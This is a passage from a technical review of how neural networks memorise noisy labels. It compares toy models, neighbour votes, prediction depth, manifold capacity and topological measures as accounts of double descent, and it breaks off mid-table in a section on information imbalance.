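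Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, describe double descent over epochs by following the hidden layers and the output layer separately, without using separate pathways. In their example, the classes became harder to tell apart in the penultimate activations while test accuracy was falling. During the recovery, the wrong labels came to dominate the updates to the output layer. Training without label noise removed both effects and the double descent. This account also has a gap, because it isn't obvious why test accuracy should recover while wrong labels dominate the updates.

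### A toy model with no separate pathway

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates that simple assumptions are enough to produce the falling similarity. In the model, a late layer represents each picture as the sum of two vectors. The first has length a and a direction set by the picture's true class. The second has length b and a direction set by the assigned label. The ten class directions and ten label directions are all perpendicular to each other.

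A correctly labelled frog is then a × (true class frog) + b × (label frog), and a frog labelled "ship" is a × (true class frog) + b × (label ship). When we average all the mislabelled frogs, the true-class part stays at length a. The label part is spread over nine perpendicular directions with a weight of b/9 each, so its length is only b/3. The two averages have nothing in common except the true-class part, and their cosine similarity is

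a² / √((a² + b²)(a² + b²/9)).

With a = 1, the similarity is 1 for b = 0, 0.67 for b = 1 and 0.37 for b = 2. It falls only because the layer starts to encode the label that the network will output. If b grows during training and from each layer to the next, the model reproduces both main trends that Kubo and colleagues observed.

One could build this layer from twenty ReLU neurons, ten for true classes and ten for labels. The neuron for the label "ship" would be active both for frogs mislabelled as ships and for correctly labelled ships, so no neuron would respond only to mislabelled pictures. The model doesn't specify how the earlier layers recognise a particular mislabelled frog and turn on the "ship" neuron. They might use special neurons for this or the same neurons that recognise frogs in general, and the similarity would be the same either way.

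Some theory supports perpendicular directions. Late in training, a network tends to map all the examples of one class to nearly the same penultimate activation, which researchers call neural collapse. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) analysed a simplified model of neural collapse in which activations can take any non-negative values. They proved that under mild conditions the best solution has class averages that are equal in length and perpendicular to each other. The training loss depends only on assigned labels, so this result supports perpendicular label directions but not the separate set of true-class directions. The toy model doesn't depend heavily on that second set. If each label shares a direction with its class, the similarity still falls, though more slowly, to 0.95 for b = 1 and 0.83 for b = 2.

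The toy model also reproduces the pattern in the test images. A test image has no assigned label, so its second vector represents the label the network predicts. A correctly classified test frog then has the same activation as a correctly labelled training frog. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, misclassified test frogs have the same average activation as mislabelled training frogs, because in both groups the network outputs something other than "frog" for a frog. Their average has a similarity of 1 to that of the mislabelled frogs and 0.67 or 0.37 to that of the correctly labelled frogs.

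The network has not been trained on the test images, so its label signal for them may be weaker. This could also explain the smaller gap for correctly predicted test images. If b is 2 for training images and 1 for test images, the similarity between correctly predicted test frogs and mislabelled training frogs is 0.59, compared with 0.37 between the two training groups. The correctly predicted test frogs still have a similarity of 0.95 to the correctly labelled training frogs.

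The weak separation in MLP3 can also be explained, even though that network fitted the wrong labels as well as the other networks did. Suppose that b is only 0.2, but the output layer gives label directions six times as much weight as true-class directions. For a frog labelled "ship", the ship score is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the frog score is 1, so the network predicts "ship", yet the similarity between the group averages is 0.98. How far the averages separate therefore depends on how much of the fitting happens in the hidden layers and how much in the output weights, as well as on how much the network has memorised.

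### What the averages hide

In the toy model, the average mislabelled frog does not resemble any individual mislabelled frog. With a = 1 and b = 2, the similarity between the average correctly labelled frog and the average mislabelled frog is 0.37, but the similarity between one correctly labelled frog and one mislabelled frog is only 0.2. Two frogs with different wrong labels, such as "ship" and "cat", also have a similarity of 0.2, so they are as far from each other as from the correctly labelled frogs. Averaging makes these nine separate groups look like one. Baygorrea and Gomes warn of the same effect in a network's outputs, where confident predictions for different classes can average out to something close to uniform.

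Averaging can also remove much of what the network has memorised. To fit a wrong label, a network has to respond to details of the individual picture. If each of the 1,500 mislabelled frog pictures adds its own vector to the layer's activations, and these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is about 39 times shorter than any one of them. The average activations of correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures could therefore have a similarity near 1 even if the layer carries strong signals specific to each mislabelled picture.

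Nguyen and colleagues avoided this cancellation by summing distances for individual examples. For each training example with a corrupted label, they computed the distance between its penultimate-layer activation and the average activation for unseen test images of its true class. They trained each network ten times from different random seeds. The sum measures how far the mislabelled examples have moved, but not whether they have moved in a common direction, as they might if they shared a pathway.

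The results in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (Gu, 2024) conflict with those of Kubo and colleagues on whether correctly labelled and mislabelled examples move apart at all. Kubo and colleagues attribute the conflict to network size, because Gu's fully connected networks had a single hidden layer of at most 1,000 neurons.

### How similar unrelated pictures are

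Whether a cosine similarity of 0.7 is high depends on how similar unrelated pictures are in the same layer. ReLU neurons never output negative numbers, so the cosine similarity between two of their activation vectors can't be negative. If the neurons' outputs for two pictures were independent draws from a zero-mean normal distribution with negative values replaced by zero, the similarity in a wide layer would be about 0.32.

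Real networks often have a much higher baseline similarity. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured an average similarity of 0.99 between the activations of different pictures in an image network with random weights, and 0.56 in a trained one. They also proved that passing two vectors through a wide random ReLU layer will very probably make them more similar, unless they already point in nearly the same direction. Language models can have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a mean similarity of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2, an early language model.

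This background can hide much of the separation. Suppose every picture in the toy model also has a common vector of length 2, perpendicular to the others. For a = 1 and b = 2, the similarity between the two averages rises from 0.37 to 0.71, although the label signal is unchanged. Differences in similarity between layers, or between MLP3 and MLP7, may therefore reflect differences in background as well as in separation. However, a change in background cannot create separation where there is none, because two averages that point in the same direction would have a similarity of 1 with any background.

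A single neuron can have the same effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes two layers of a language model in which one neuron accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between random words. Neuron 1462 may not be that dominant. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, an activation 10 times the root mean square of the others contributes about 5% of the vector's squared length, and it would have to be about 45 times the root mean square to contribute half. Whether neuron 1462 hides any separation in the second layer therefore depends on how far its activation exceeds 10 times the root mean square.

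The usual remedy is to subtract the average activation before computing the cosine. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends this for the related task of matching neurons to concepts, where adding 1 to every activation made cosine similarity almost useless as a score. For the frogs, the average to subtract is the one over all the training pictures. In the toy model the similarity is then 0.62 for b = 1 and 0.24 for b = 2, whatever the length of the common vector. Subtracting the average of the frogs alone would make the similarity −1 however little the two groups had separated, because together they make up all the frogs, and so their averages would lie on opposite sides of the average for all frogs.

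### A comparison that could tell the explanations apart

In the toy model, being mislabelled gives pictures nothing in common. If the network instead processes mislabelled pictures along a shared pathway, we would expect their activations to share a component that those of correctly labelled pictures lack. Comparing correctly labelled frogs with mislabelled frogs can't show whether this component exists, because the two groups also differ in their assigned labels.

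A better test would compare mislabelled groups that share neither a true class nor an assigned label, such as frogs labelled "ship" and cats labelled "truck". A shared class or label could not then explain any similarity beyond the normal level for unrelated groups. Two control comparisons would measure that level, one between mislabelled frogs and correctly labelled trucks and one between two correctly labelled classes.

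The table gives the toy model's predictions for a = b = 1 with 30% of labels wrong, after subtracting the average over all pictures. In the last column, every mislabelled picture also has a common vector of length 1.

| Groups compared | No common component | Common component in mislabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Frogs labelled "ship" and cats labelled "truck" | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Frogs labelled "ship" and correctly labelled trucks | −0.11 | −0.20 |
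| Correctly labelled cats and correctly labelled trucks | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Subtracting the average makes the common component easier to detect. With a background vector of length 2 left in, the first comparison would give 0.67 without the common component and 0.71 with it, a difference that is easy to miss. The test requires only the saved activations and a record of the true labels, with no new training. Ten classes give 2,520 pairs of mislabelled groups in which all four class names differ. Each group would contain about 167 CIFAR-10 pictures at 30% noise.

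If the mislabelled groups did resemble each other, something other than specialised neurons might be the cause. For example, the network may be less confident about pictures it has had to memorise, and lower confidence could affect all their activations in a similar way. A lack of resemblance wouldn't rule out specialised neurons either, since each mislabelled picture might rely on a few of its own. Finding out whether such neurons exist requires experiments on the neurons themselves, such as those in which Liu and Lu found the rule and the memorised answers entangled across the same neurons.

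## Where mislabelled examples sit among their nearest neighbours

To find where an individual mislabelled frog ends up, which average activations can't show, one can look up the correctly labelled pictures with the most similar activations and check whether they are frogs. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) did this for networks of many widths in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*. In wide fully connected networks, almost every mislabelled picture still had neighbours from its true class. This result and the growing separation that Kubo and colleagues found can both be true of the same network, although they seem to contradict each other.

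### Counting the neighbours

For each mislabelled training example, Gu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between its penultimate activation and that of every correctly labelled training example. They then take the most common label among the k most similar examples. P is the share of mislabelled examples for which this label is the true class. The table shows four invented cases with k = 5.

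| Mislabelled picture | Labels of the five nearest correctly labelled pictures | Majority | Counts towards P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled "ship" | frog, frog, ship, frog, cat | frog | yes |
| Frog labelled "cat" | cat, cat, frog, cat, cat | cat | no |
| Ship labelled "truck" | ship, ship, ship, ship, ship | ship | yes |
| Dog labelled "deer" | cat, dog, cat, cat, deer | cat | no |

Here P is 50%. The calculation doesn't use the network's output, so the first frog counts towards P even if the network has memorised the label "ship". The dog fails because it sits among cats, regardless of its wrong label. With ten equally common classes, P would be about 10% if the activations held no information about the classes.

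Gu and colleagues trained three families of networks with 10% and 20% label noise, without data augmentation or explicit regularisation, and averaged the results over repeated runs. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. ResNet18 is a smaller version of ResNet-34.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 4,000 from MNIST | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 |
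| Layers before the output layer | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Epochs | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| P before the network is wide enough to fit every label | around 70% | rises to about 60%, then falls | rises, then falls |
| P in wider networks | nearly 100% | back to about 60% | zero |

In the fully connected and convolutional networks, P rose and fell with test accuracy. Once the fully connected networks were wide enough to fit every label, their test accuracy climbed to 85% as P approached 100%. Once the ResNets were wide enough to fit every label, P fell to zero and stayed there, with nearly all the mislabelled pictures having neighbours from their assigned class.

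### Isolated wrong labels

Gu and colleagues attribute the rise in P to the isolation of mislabelled examples. Suppose a frog labelled "ship" is surrounded by correctly labelled frogs in the penultimate layer. A new frog picture that resembles the mislabelled one will probably still land closer to a correctly labelled frog, so the network will classify it correctly. The wrong label then affects only a small region, and the network can memorise it with little loss of test accuracy. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent may produce this arrangement by balancing the training examples against each other, and that high-dimensional activations may leave enough room for it.

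The ResNets are a serious problem for this account, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Test error also fell a second time in the wide ResNets, although P was zero, so isolation in the penultimate layer can't be necessary for double descent. Gu and colleagues point out that with added label noise, the widest convolutional networks beat the ResNets by 5 percentage points in test accuracy. This would fit a link between P and performance, but the two families differ in many ways besides P.

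A high P is also only partial evidence of isolation. P records which correctly labelled pictures are closest, but not how close they are. A mislabelled frog could lie far from all the other pictures and still count towards P, as long as its nearest correctly labelled neighbours were frogs. The vote also excludes other mislabelled pictures, so a tight cluster of mislabelled frogs could have a P of 100%.

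Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured more directly how large a region a wrong label affects. They trained a similar family of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They then made copies of each training picture with progressively more fine detail removed, and checked the networks' predictions on them. Networks just wide enough to fit every label were very sensitive to these changes, especially around mislabelled pictures. Much wider networks confidently gave the altered copies of a mislabelled picture the same wrong label. In this sense, a wrong label affects a larger region in a wide network. Under the isolation account, its influence would shrink instead.

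However, altered copies of one photograph are much more alike than photographs of two different frogs, so a network could give the wrong label to every altered copy and still mislabel few new frogs. Gamba and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 80% of the training pictures in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent for the untouched classes but not for the corrupted ones. This confirms that memorised labels can harm predictions on new pictures, but it is a poor test of isolation because few correctly labelled pictures remained in those classes to surround the mislabelled ones.

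How a memorised label affects other pictures also depends on the random weights at the start of training. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same entirely random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on test pictures they disagreed more with one another as each became more confident. They would have agreed on test pictures too if they had all copied the label of the closest training picture, using the same measure of closeness. Networks trained with 10% or 20% label noise may well agree more, because they have a true rule to learn.

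### The 2024 follow-up

Gu returned to the question in 2024 with higher noise rates and two new measurements. P still reached about 90% in the widest fully connected networks at 40% and 60% noise. In the convolutional networks at 60% noise, P hardly changed with width. Gu suggests the vote becomes unreliable when so few pictures are correctly labelled. Gu concludes that the isolation hypothesis holds well in fully connected networks and less well in convolutional ones, and that the reverse holds in ResNets.

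The first new measurement multiplies every neuron's output in one layer by every neuron's output in another, and averages these products over all the pictures the network puts in the same class. Gu compared the resulting averages between classes by cosine similarity. For the input and hidden layer of the fully connected networks at 20% noise, the similarity between classes peaked around the width at which the networks fitted every label, then fell to about 0.6 in wider networks. The second measurement estimates how much activations vary within a class. This estimate also peaked near that width and fell in wider networks.

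Gu concludes that wide networks have simpler and more distinct activation patterns for each class. But a frog that the network has learned to classify as "ship" is grouped with the ships, so neither measurement compares correctly labelled frogs with mislabelled ones.

### Network size and the apparent conflict

Kubo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the small size of Gu and colleagues' fully connected networks. They add that the larger convolutional networks and ResNets showed more separation, which agrees with their own results.

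The widest of Gu and colleagues' fully connected networks is smaller, with about 0.8 million weights compared with 3.7 million in MLP3 and 14.4 million in MLP7. But it had only 4,000 pictures to fit, or about 200 weights per picture. MLP5 had about 184 per picture, and its average activations separated strongly. P also rose as the fully connected networks got wider. If extra size pushed mislabelled pictures away from their true class, we would expect P to fall.

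The two measurements can be consistent. In the toy model from the comparison of averages, each activation has a true-class part of length a and a label part of length b. A frog labelled "ship" shares its true-class part with correctly labelled frogs and its label part with correctly labelled ships. Its cosine similarity is therefore a²/(a² + b²) to the frogs and b²/(a² + b²) to the ships, so the frogs are closer when b is smaller than a.

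| b (with a = 1) | Similarity of the two frog averages | Mislabelled frog to correctly labelled frogs | Mislabelled frog to correctly labelled ships | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0% |

As the label part grows, the average activations move steadily apart, but P stays at 100% until the label part becomes the longer of the two. At b = 0.9, the averages are considerably further apart than at b = 0, yet every mislabelled frog still has only correctly labelled frogs as its nearest neighbours. By then the network can have memorised every wrong label, as in the explanation of MLP3's weak separation.

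Conversely, if all pictures share a common vector of length 2, the two averages have a similarity of 0.89 at b = 1.1, but P is zero. Neither measure determines the other, so comparing the two studies properly would require computing both measures on the same networks.

In real networks the two parts vary from picture to picture, so P would change more gradually. The convolutional networks' 60% might mean that some mislabelled pictures have moved to their assigned class and others haven't. It might also mean that the networks confuse similar animals, as with the dog among cats. Running the same vote on test pictures would help distinguish these explanations, because test pictures have no assigned label to pull them away from their true class.

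An example's neighbours also depend on how one defines similarity. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares examples by how their losses change together when the network's weights are slightly disturbed. By this measure, mislabelled pictures form a cluster of their own. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) examines neighbourhoods in the output scores before softmax. In it, nearly all the examples with the lowest neighbourhood scores, which are out of place in their labelled class, are ones that networks fit only after training on them. These results concern losses and outputs, so they don't contradict a high P in the penultimate layer.

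### Prediction depth

P is calculated in one layer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took similar votes throughout the network, from the input to the softmax output. Each vote was the majority label among an example's 30 nearest training examples. The example's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote and all later ones match the network's final prediction.

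Suppose a network has memorised the wrong label, "ship", for an image of a frog. If the most common label among the image's nearest neighbours is "frog" at the input and after each of the first four hidden layers, and "ship" from the fifth onwards, the image's prediction depth is five. A correctly labelled frog has a prediction depth of zero if the most common label among its neighbours is "frog" at the input and after every layer.

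The frog labelled "ship" shows why mislabelled pictures tend to have a high depth. Suppose an early layer groups pictures purely by appearance, so that all 30 of the frog's neighbours are frogs. If 40% of labels are wrong, about 18 of these neighbours are labelled "frog" and only one or two are labelled "ship". "Ship" can become the most common label among the neighbours only in a layer that places the picture near others labelled "ship".

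Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. In early layers, a vote among a mislabelled picture's nearest neighbours usually gave its original class, and in late layers it gave the assigned one. During training, the network's own predictions for these pictures also changed from the original class to the assigned one. More generally, examples that the network learned later had a higher prediction depth on average.

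Prediction depth marks the layer where the assigned label starts to win the vote. In the toy model, the vote changes when b passes a, but the label part may have been growing for several layers before that, so a late change in the vote does not prove that only the late layers memorise.

Blurry or unusual pictures can also have a high depth, so a high depth alone does not show that a picture is mislabelled. To distinguish kinds of difficulty, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 ResNet18 networks, each time leaving out a random tenth of the training pictures. They found that mislabelled pictures typically have a low depth when left out and a high depth when included. For example, a network that has not trained on the frog labelled "ship" quickly and confidently classifies it as a frog. Some correctly labelled pictures follow the same pattern, such as birds against a blue sky, which look like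 aeroplanes.

The switch from true class to assigned label may also explain why P differed so much between the three families of networks. P was nearly 100% with one layer before the output, about 60% with four, and zero with seventeen. In the shallowest networks, the switch from "frog" to "ship" may happen mostly in the output layer, while in a ResNet it is complete by the penultimate layer. Gu and colleagues likewise attribute the ResNet result partly to its additional layers. However, the dataset and type of network changed along with the depth, so checking this explanation would require calculating P in every layer of a single network.

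Researchers still use prediction depth. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds it into a visual tool for inspecting difficult pictures, and *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) applies it to training data with wrong numerical values instead of wrong classes. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) relies on the related idea that later layers overfit wrong labels more, so it uses intermediate layers to find label errors, although these layers hold somewhat less detailed information about the pictures.

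*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern in large pretrained models for tabular data. Predictions settled in later layers on harder tasks. The paper also divided each example's distance to the nearest example of another class by its distance to the nearest example of the same class. The median ratio was 1.52 for examples whose predictions changed least from layer to layer, and 0.81 for a group whose predictions changed more. A frog labelled "ship" would have a low ratio under its assigned label, because it looks more like pictures labelled "frog" than like other pictures labelled "ship". But the finding concerns inherently ambiguous examples, and wrong labels might affect these models differently.

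## The shape of activation clouds: class manifolds, loops and information content

A nearest-neighbour vote shows which class a single mislabelled picture's activations lie closest to. Other methods treat all the activations of a class as a cloud of points and measure the cloud's size and shape, or how easily a flat boundary separates it from other clouds. In the most informative of these experiments, researchers measured the activations of the same mislabelled pictures twice, grouping them once by assigned label and once by true class.

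### How many clouds a layer can hold

A network turns each tiger picture in its training set into a point in a layer's activation space. These points form a cloud, called a class manifold, so a dataset with 100 classes gives 100 clouds. Suppose we toss a coin for each cloud and look for a flat boundary that separates the "heads" clouds from the "tails" clouds. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance that such a boundary exists rises from almost zero to almost one. Manifold capacity is the number of clouds divided by the number of dimensions at which that chance is one half. If 100 clouds reach that point at 2,000 dimensions, the capacity is 0.05.

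Compact clouds are easier to separate. A cloud's radius, R, is its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. Both depend mainly on the points that determine where the boundary can go. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give the approximation

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

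With R = 1 and D = 40, the capacity is 0.05. Halving R raises the capacity to 0.125, so 100 clouds would need only 800 dimensions. Halving D instead raises it to 0.1, so they would need 1,000.

Capacity also has a lower limit. In N dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate up to about 2N unrelated points, however they are assigned to its two sides. If the 50 points in each cloud are unrelated, it can separate 2N/50 clouds, which gives a capacity of 0.04.

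### The same pictures under two labels

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used capacity to find where a network memorises. They randomly redrew half the labels of CIFAR-100 and trained VGG-16 until it had fitted nearly all the labels. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, about 1% of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, too few to matter much here. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and measured clouds of 50 pictures per class.

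Stephenson and colleagues placed a tiger picture labelled "bus" in the bus cloud for one analysis and in the tiger cloud for the other. The picture's activation is the same in both, so any difference in capacity must come from the grouping. If we compared correctly labelled tigers with mislabelled ones instead, a difference could also come from the pictures, since each group contains different ones.

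At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the network grouped mislabelled tigers together much as it grouped tigers in the test set. Capacity for the true classes rose from layer to layer, even though training had pushed the network towards the wrong labels, while capacity for the assigned labels stayed near its minimum in every layer. After memorisation, the early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the pictures by true class. But from the twelfth of the thirteen convolutional layers onwards, capacity rose steeply for the assigned labels and fell for the true classes.

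The toy model from the comparison of averages, which has a true-class part of length a and a label part of length b, gives a simple reason for this exchange. In a cloud of tigers with random wrong labels, the pictures share the true-class part and differ in the label part, so the radius is about b/a. In a cloud of assorted pictures wrongly labelled "bus", the radius is about a/b. As b grows, the tiger cloud gets looser and the bus cloud tighter. The true-class part keeps its full length, so a lower capacity for true classes doesn't mean the late layers have lost them. Nguyen and colleagues also link memorisation to looser clouds in the penultimate layer.

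How far back the regrouping reaches depends on the network. Stephenson and colleagues found it in the last two layers they analysed in ResNet-18 and, more weakly, in the last three in AlexNet, an older convolutional network. In a fully connected network trained on artificial data, it began after the second of five hidden layers. The networks in which Kubo and colleagues compared averages were also fully connected, so the "late" layers may make up a much larger share of those networks than of VGG-16. Weak gradients don't explain why the early layers of VGG-16 changed so little, because the gradients there remained substantial until well after memorisation.

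If memorisation of the wrong labels depends on the late layers, returning those layers to an earlier state should undo it. Stephenson and colleagues tested this by taking the fully trained VGG-16 and resetting one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its peak, although the three layers after it kept their final weights. Resetting an early layer made performance worse the further back they went. In ResNet-18, resetting the last convolutional layer worked best when they returned it to its random starting weights.

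This experiment shows that changing a late layer can reverse most of the damage to test accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the layer stores the wrong labels, which remains in dispute. Memorising a label may depend on several layers together, so changing any one of them could be enough to undo it.

Stephenson and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s of different widths after redrawing 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels. At the end of training, the dimension of the activation clouds for test images fell, rose and fell again as width increased, while their radius changed in only one direction. Test error showed double descent over the same widths. High-dimensional clouds are harder to separate, which would explain the extra errors, but Stephenson and colleagues leave open why the dimension changes this way.

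### Measuring loops

Capacity measures how easily flat boundaries can separate clouds, but two clouds with the same capacity can have quite different shapes. Persistent homology describes shape more directly, often by measuring loops. Four points at the corners of a square with side length 1 are enough to demonstrate it.

1. Set a distance threshold of zero and gradually raise it, connecting any two points that are no further apart than the threshold.
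2. At a threshold of 1, the sides of the square connect and form a loop around an empty middle.
3. Whenever three points are all connected to one another, fill in the triangle between them. At a threshold of 1.41, the diagonals connect, triangles cover the middle and the loop disappears.
4. Subtract the threshold at which the loop formed from the one at which it filled. The loop's lifetime is 1.41 − 1 = 0.41.

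The clearer the ring, the longer its loop lasts. With twelve points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the loop forms at a threshold of 0.52 and fills at 1.73, so its lifetime is 1.21. A cloud of several hundred activations has many loops, which form and fill at different thresholds. The sum of their lifetimes is the total loop lifetime, or total persistence.

Doubling every activation doubles every distance. The square's loop then forms at 2 and fills at 2.83, so its lifetime doubles to 0.83, although the shape is still a square. The raw total can therefore rise just because the activation vectors have become longer. Dividing it by a length that grows at the same rate, such as the cloud's diameter, corrects for this. So does dividing it by the sum of the thresholds at which separate pieces of the cloud join. The square's four points need three joins, all at a threshold of 1, so the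 ratio is 0.41/3 = 0.14. After doubling, it is 0.83/6, still 0.14.

### Loops among mislabelled training pictures

Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared the loops formed by correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures within the same ResNet-18 in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*. They used the same 4,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 400 from each class, in every run and at every epoch they tested. They redrew 25% or 50% of the training labels from all ten classes and counted only the labels that ended up wrong, about 22.5% or 45% of the total, as mislabelled. At each setting they trained eight networks with different seeds and measured loops among 300 pictures from each group.

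At epoch 10 they found no difference between the groups. At epoch 25 only the number of loops differed, and only at the lower setting. By epoch 50, the end of training, the total loop lifetime was higher for mislabelled pictures in all eight networks at both settings. The table gives the median for mislabelled pictures divided by the median for correctly labelled ones.

| Measurement at epoch 50 | 25% of labels redrawn | 50% of labels redrawn |
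|---|---|---|
| Total loop lifetime | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Total loop lifetime divided by the sum of joining thresholds | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Total loop lifetime divided by diameter | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Number of loops | 1.24 | 1.36 |

A longer average activation can't explain these differences, because the last three measurements don't change when all activations grow by the same factor. The differences went in the same direction in 63 of the 64 comparisons behind the table. The exception was one network at the lower setting, on the measurement that uses diameter.

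The difference appeared even though the networks had memorised few of the wrong labels. They still predicted the true class for 71–79% of the mislabelled pictures and the assigned label for only 7–11%. If the predictions that missed the true class had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2–3% of the mislabelled pictures would have matched their assigned label by chance, so some memorisation had begun. Mislabelled pictures can evidently become different as a group before the network's predictions for most of them change. The toy model allows for this, since the label part can grow for a long time before it outweighs the true-class part. However, the memorised minority may account for some of the difference, because the comparison pools all the mislabelled pictures.

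The loops themselves probably do not matter. For each class in each group, Sun and colleagues calculated the average activation and the covariance, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. They drew random points from Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with the same averages and covariances, then subtracted the loop lifetime of these artificial clouds from that of the real ones. The remainder did not differ detectably between correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures. A simple explanation is that mislabelled frogs spread out more because training pulls them towards nine different wrong labels, and averages and covariances already describe that kind of spread.

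The loops also don't show which examples are mislabelled. In a small experiment with two clusters of points and wrong labels near the boundary between them, total loop lifetime tended to rise with the share of wrong labels. But across 20 seeds, Sun and colleagues found no sign that mislabelled points were especially common in the longest-lived loops.

### What loops reveal about the amount of noise

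Sun and colleagues also compared networks trained with different amounts of label noise, this time using test images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18s trained with half the labels redrawn started with a lower total loop lifetime than those trained on correct labels, but had a higher one from epoch 30, or from epoch 20 after various corrections for scale. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18s showed no crossover in any of three seeds, with or without the corrections.

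Whether crossover happens also depends on the architecture. Sun and colleagues trained three ResNet-34s on correct CIFAR-10 labels and saw that the networks' loop lifetimes stayed high. They predicted that networks trained on noisy labels would not overtake these three, and all six such networks stayed below. The direction of the early effect varies too, since wrong labels lowered total loop lifetime in the image experiments but raised it for a language model trained to classify news articles. One would therefore have to calibrate total loop lifetime for each combination of dataset and network before using it to measure label noise.

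The average length of the activation vectors worked better than raw loop lifetime for estimating the noise rate. It ignores shape altogether and is much easier to compute. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line between each measurement at epoch 10 and the noise setting, separately for five combinations of dataset and network. Activation length explained 93.6% of the variation on average, compared with 90.8% for raw loop lifetime. Without the networks trained on entirely random labels, the figures were 89.2% and 72.9%. They fitted and scored the lines on the same runs, so both measurements might do worse on new ones.

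### Adding and removing memorised labels

Another topological method, Topo², divides loops into those within a class and those that connect different classes. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels*, applied it to test pictures while varying how much a network had memorised. They first trained networks with the loss on every mislabelled example set to zero. These networks output the assigned label for only about 0.4% of the mislabelled examples. They then continued training with more and more of the mislabelled examples included. As the networks memorised these examples, the number of cross-class loops rose in three runs, from 90 to 221, from 91 to 254 and from 111 to 219.

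They also reversed the process on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They took a network that had memorised 99.9% of its wrong labels and continued training it on correctly labelled examples only. The memorised share dropped to 11%, and test accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, close to the level of a network that had never learned the wrong labels. Because these experiments change the training directly, they are better evidence that memorising wrong labels alters how a network arranges new pictures than a correlation would be.

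The cross-class count, however, seems to measure how mixed the classes are among near neighbours more than any large-scale loop structure. In tests on artificial clouds, Zhang and colleagues found 31 cross-class loops for two interleaved crescents and 34 for well-separated clouds, but 157 when they moved the centres of the clouds together. The rise during memorisation may therefore reflect much the same class mixing that the nearest-neighbour measures detect, here among test pictures that the network has begun to confuse.

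The within-class count is even harder to interpret. It was often about 30 in trained networks, but Gaussian noise also gave an average of 30.3. Zhang and colleagues retrained one network with the same seed and changed only how often the program checked test accuracy. Each check used random numbers, which changed the order of the training images. The within-class count varied from 16 to 26, while test accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

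They also continued training a CIFAR-10 network on mislabelled examples alone. Its test accuracy fell from 92% to 4%, which they describe as a collapse of the network's activations. But a network whose activations were the same for every picture would always give the same answer and be right 10% of the time. The 4% accuracy suggests a simpler explanation, that the network could still distinguish the true classes and had learned to avoid the correct one. Baygorrea and Gomes saw the same effect on MNIST when every training label was wrong.

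### Information content and network size

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* compares sets of activations without using labels. Suppose we have activations for 2,000 test pictures from two networks, A and B. For each picture, we find its nearest neighbour in A and count how many other pictures are closer to it in B than that neighbour is. The information imbalance from A to B is the average of these counts multiplied by 2/2,000. It is 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also the nearest in B. If the two sets are unrelated, the average count is about 1,000 and the imbalance is about 1. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the imbalance, because it depends only on the ranking of distances.

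The result depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose the activations in A reflect both shape and colour, and those in B reflect only shape. Close neighbours in A will also be close in B, but close neighbours in B may have different colours and lie far apart in A. The imbalance is then lower from A to B than from B to A, and A is the more informative set.

The researchers trained the same kinds of fully connected and convolutional networks as Gu and colleagues, on the same amounts of MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. They varied the width and the share of wrong labels. To compare networks with the same design and training set, they trained ten from different random starting weights. The table gives the results for activations in the penultimate layer.

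| Network size | Two networks trained on the same noisy labels | One network trained on correct labels, the other on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Imbalance falls to a minimum as width grows | The network with noisy labels is slightly more informative |
| Near the size at which test error peaks | Imbalance peaks | The advantage changes sides |
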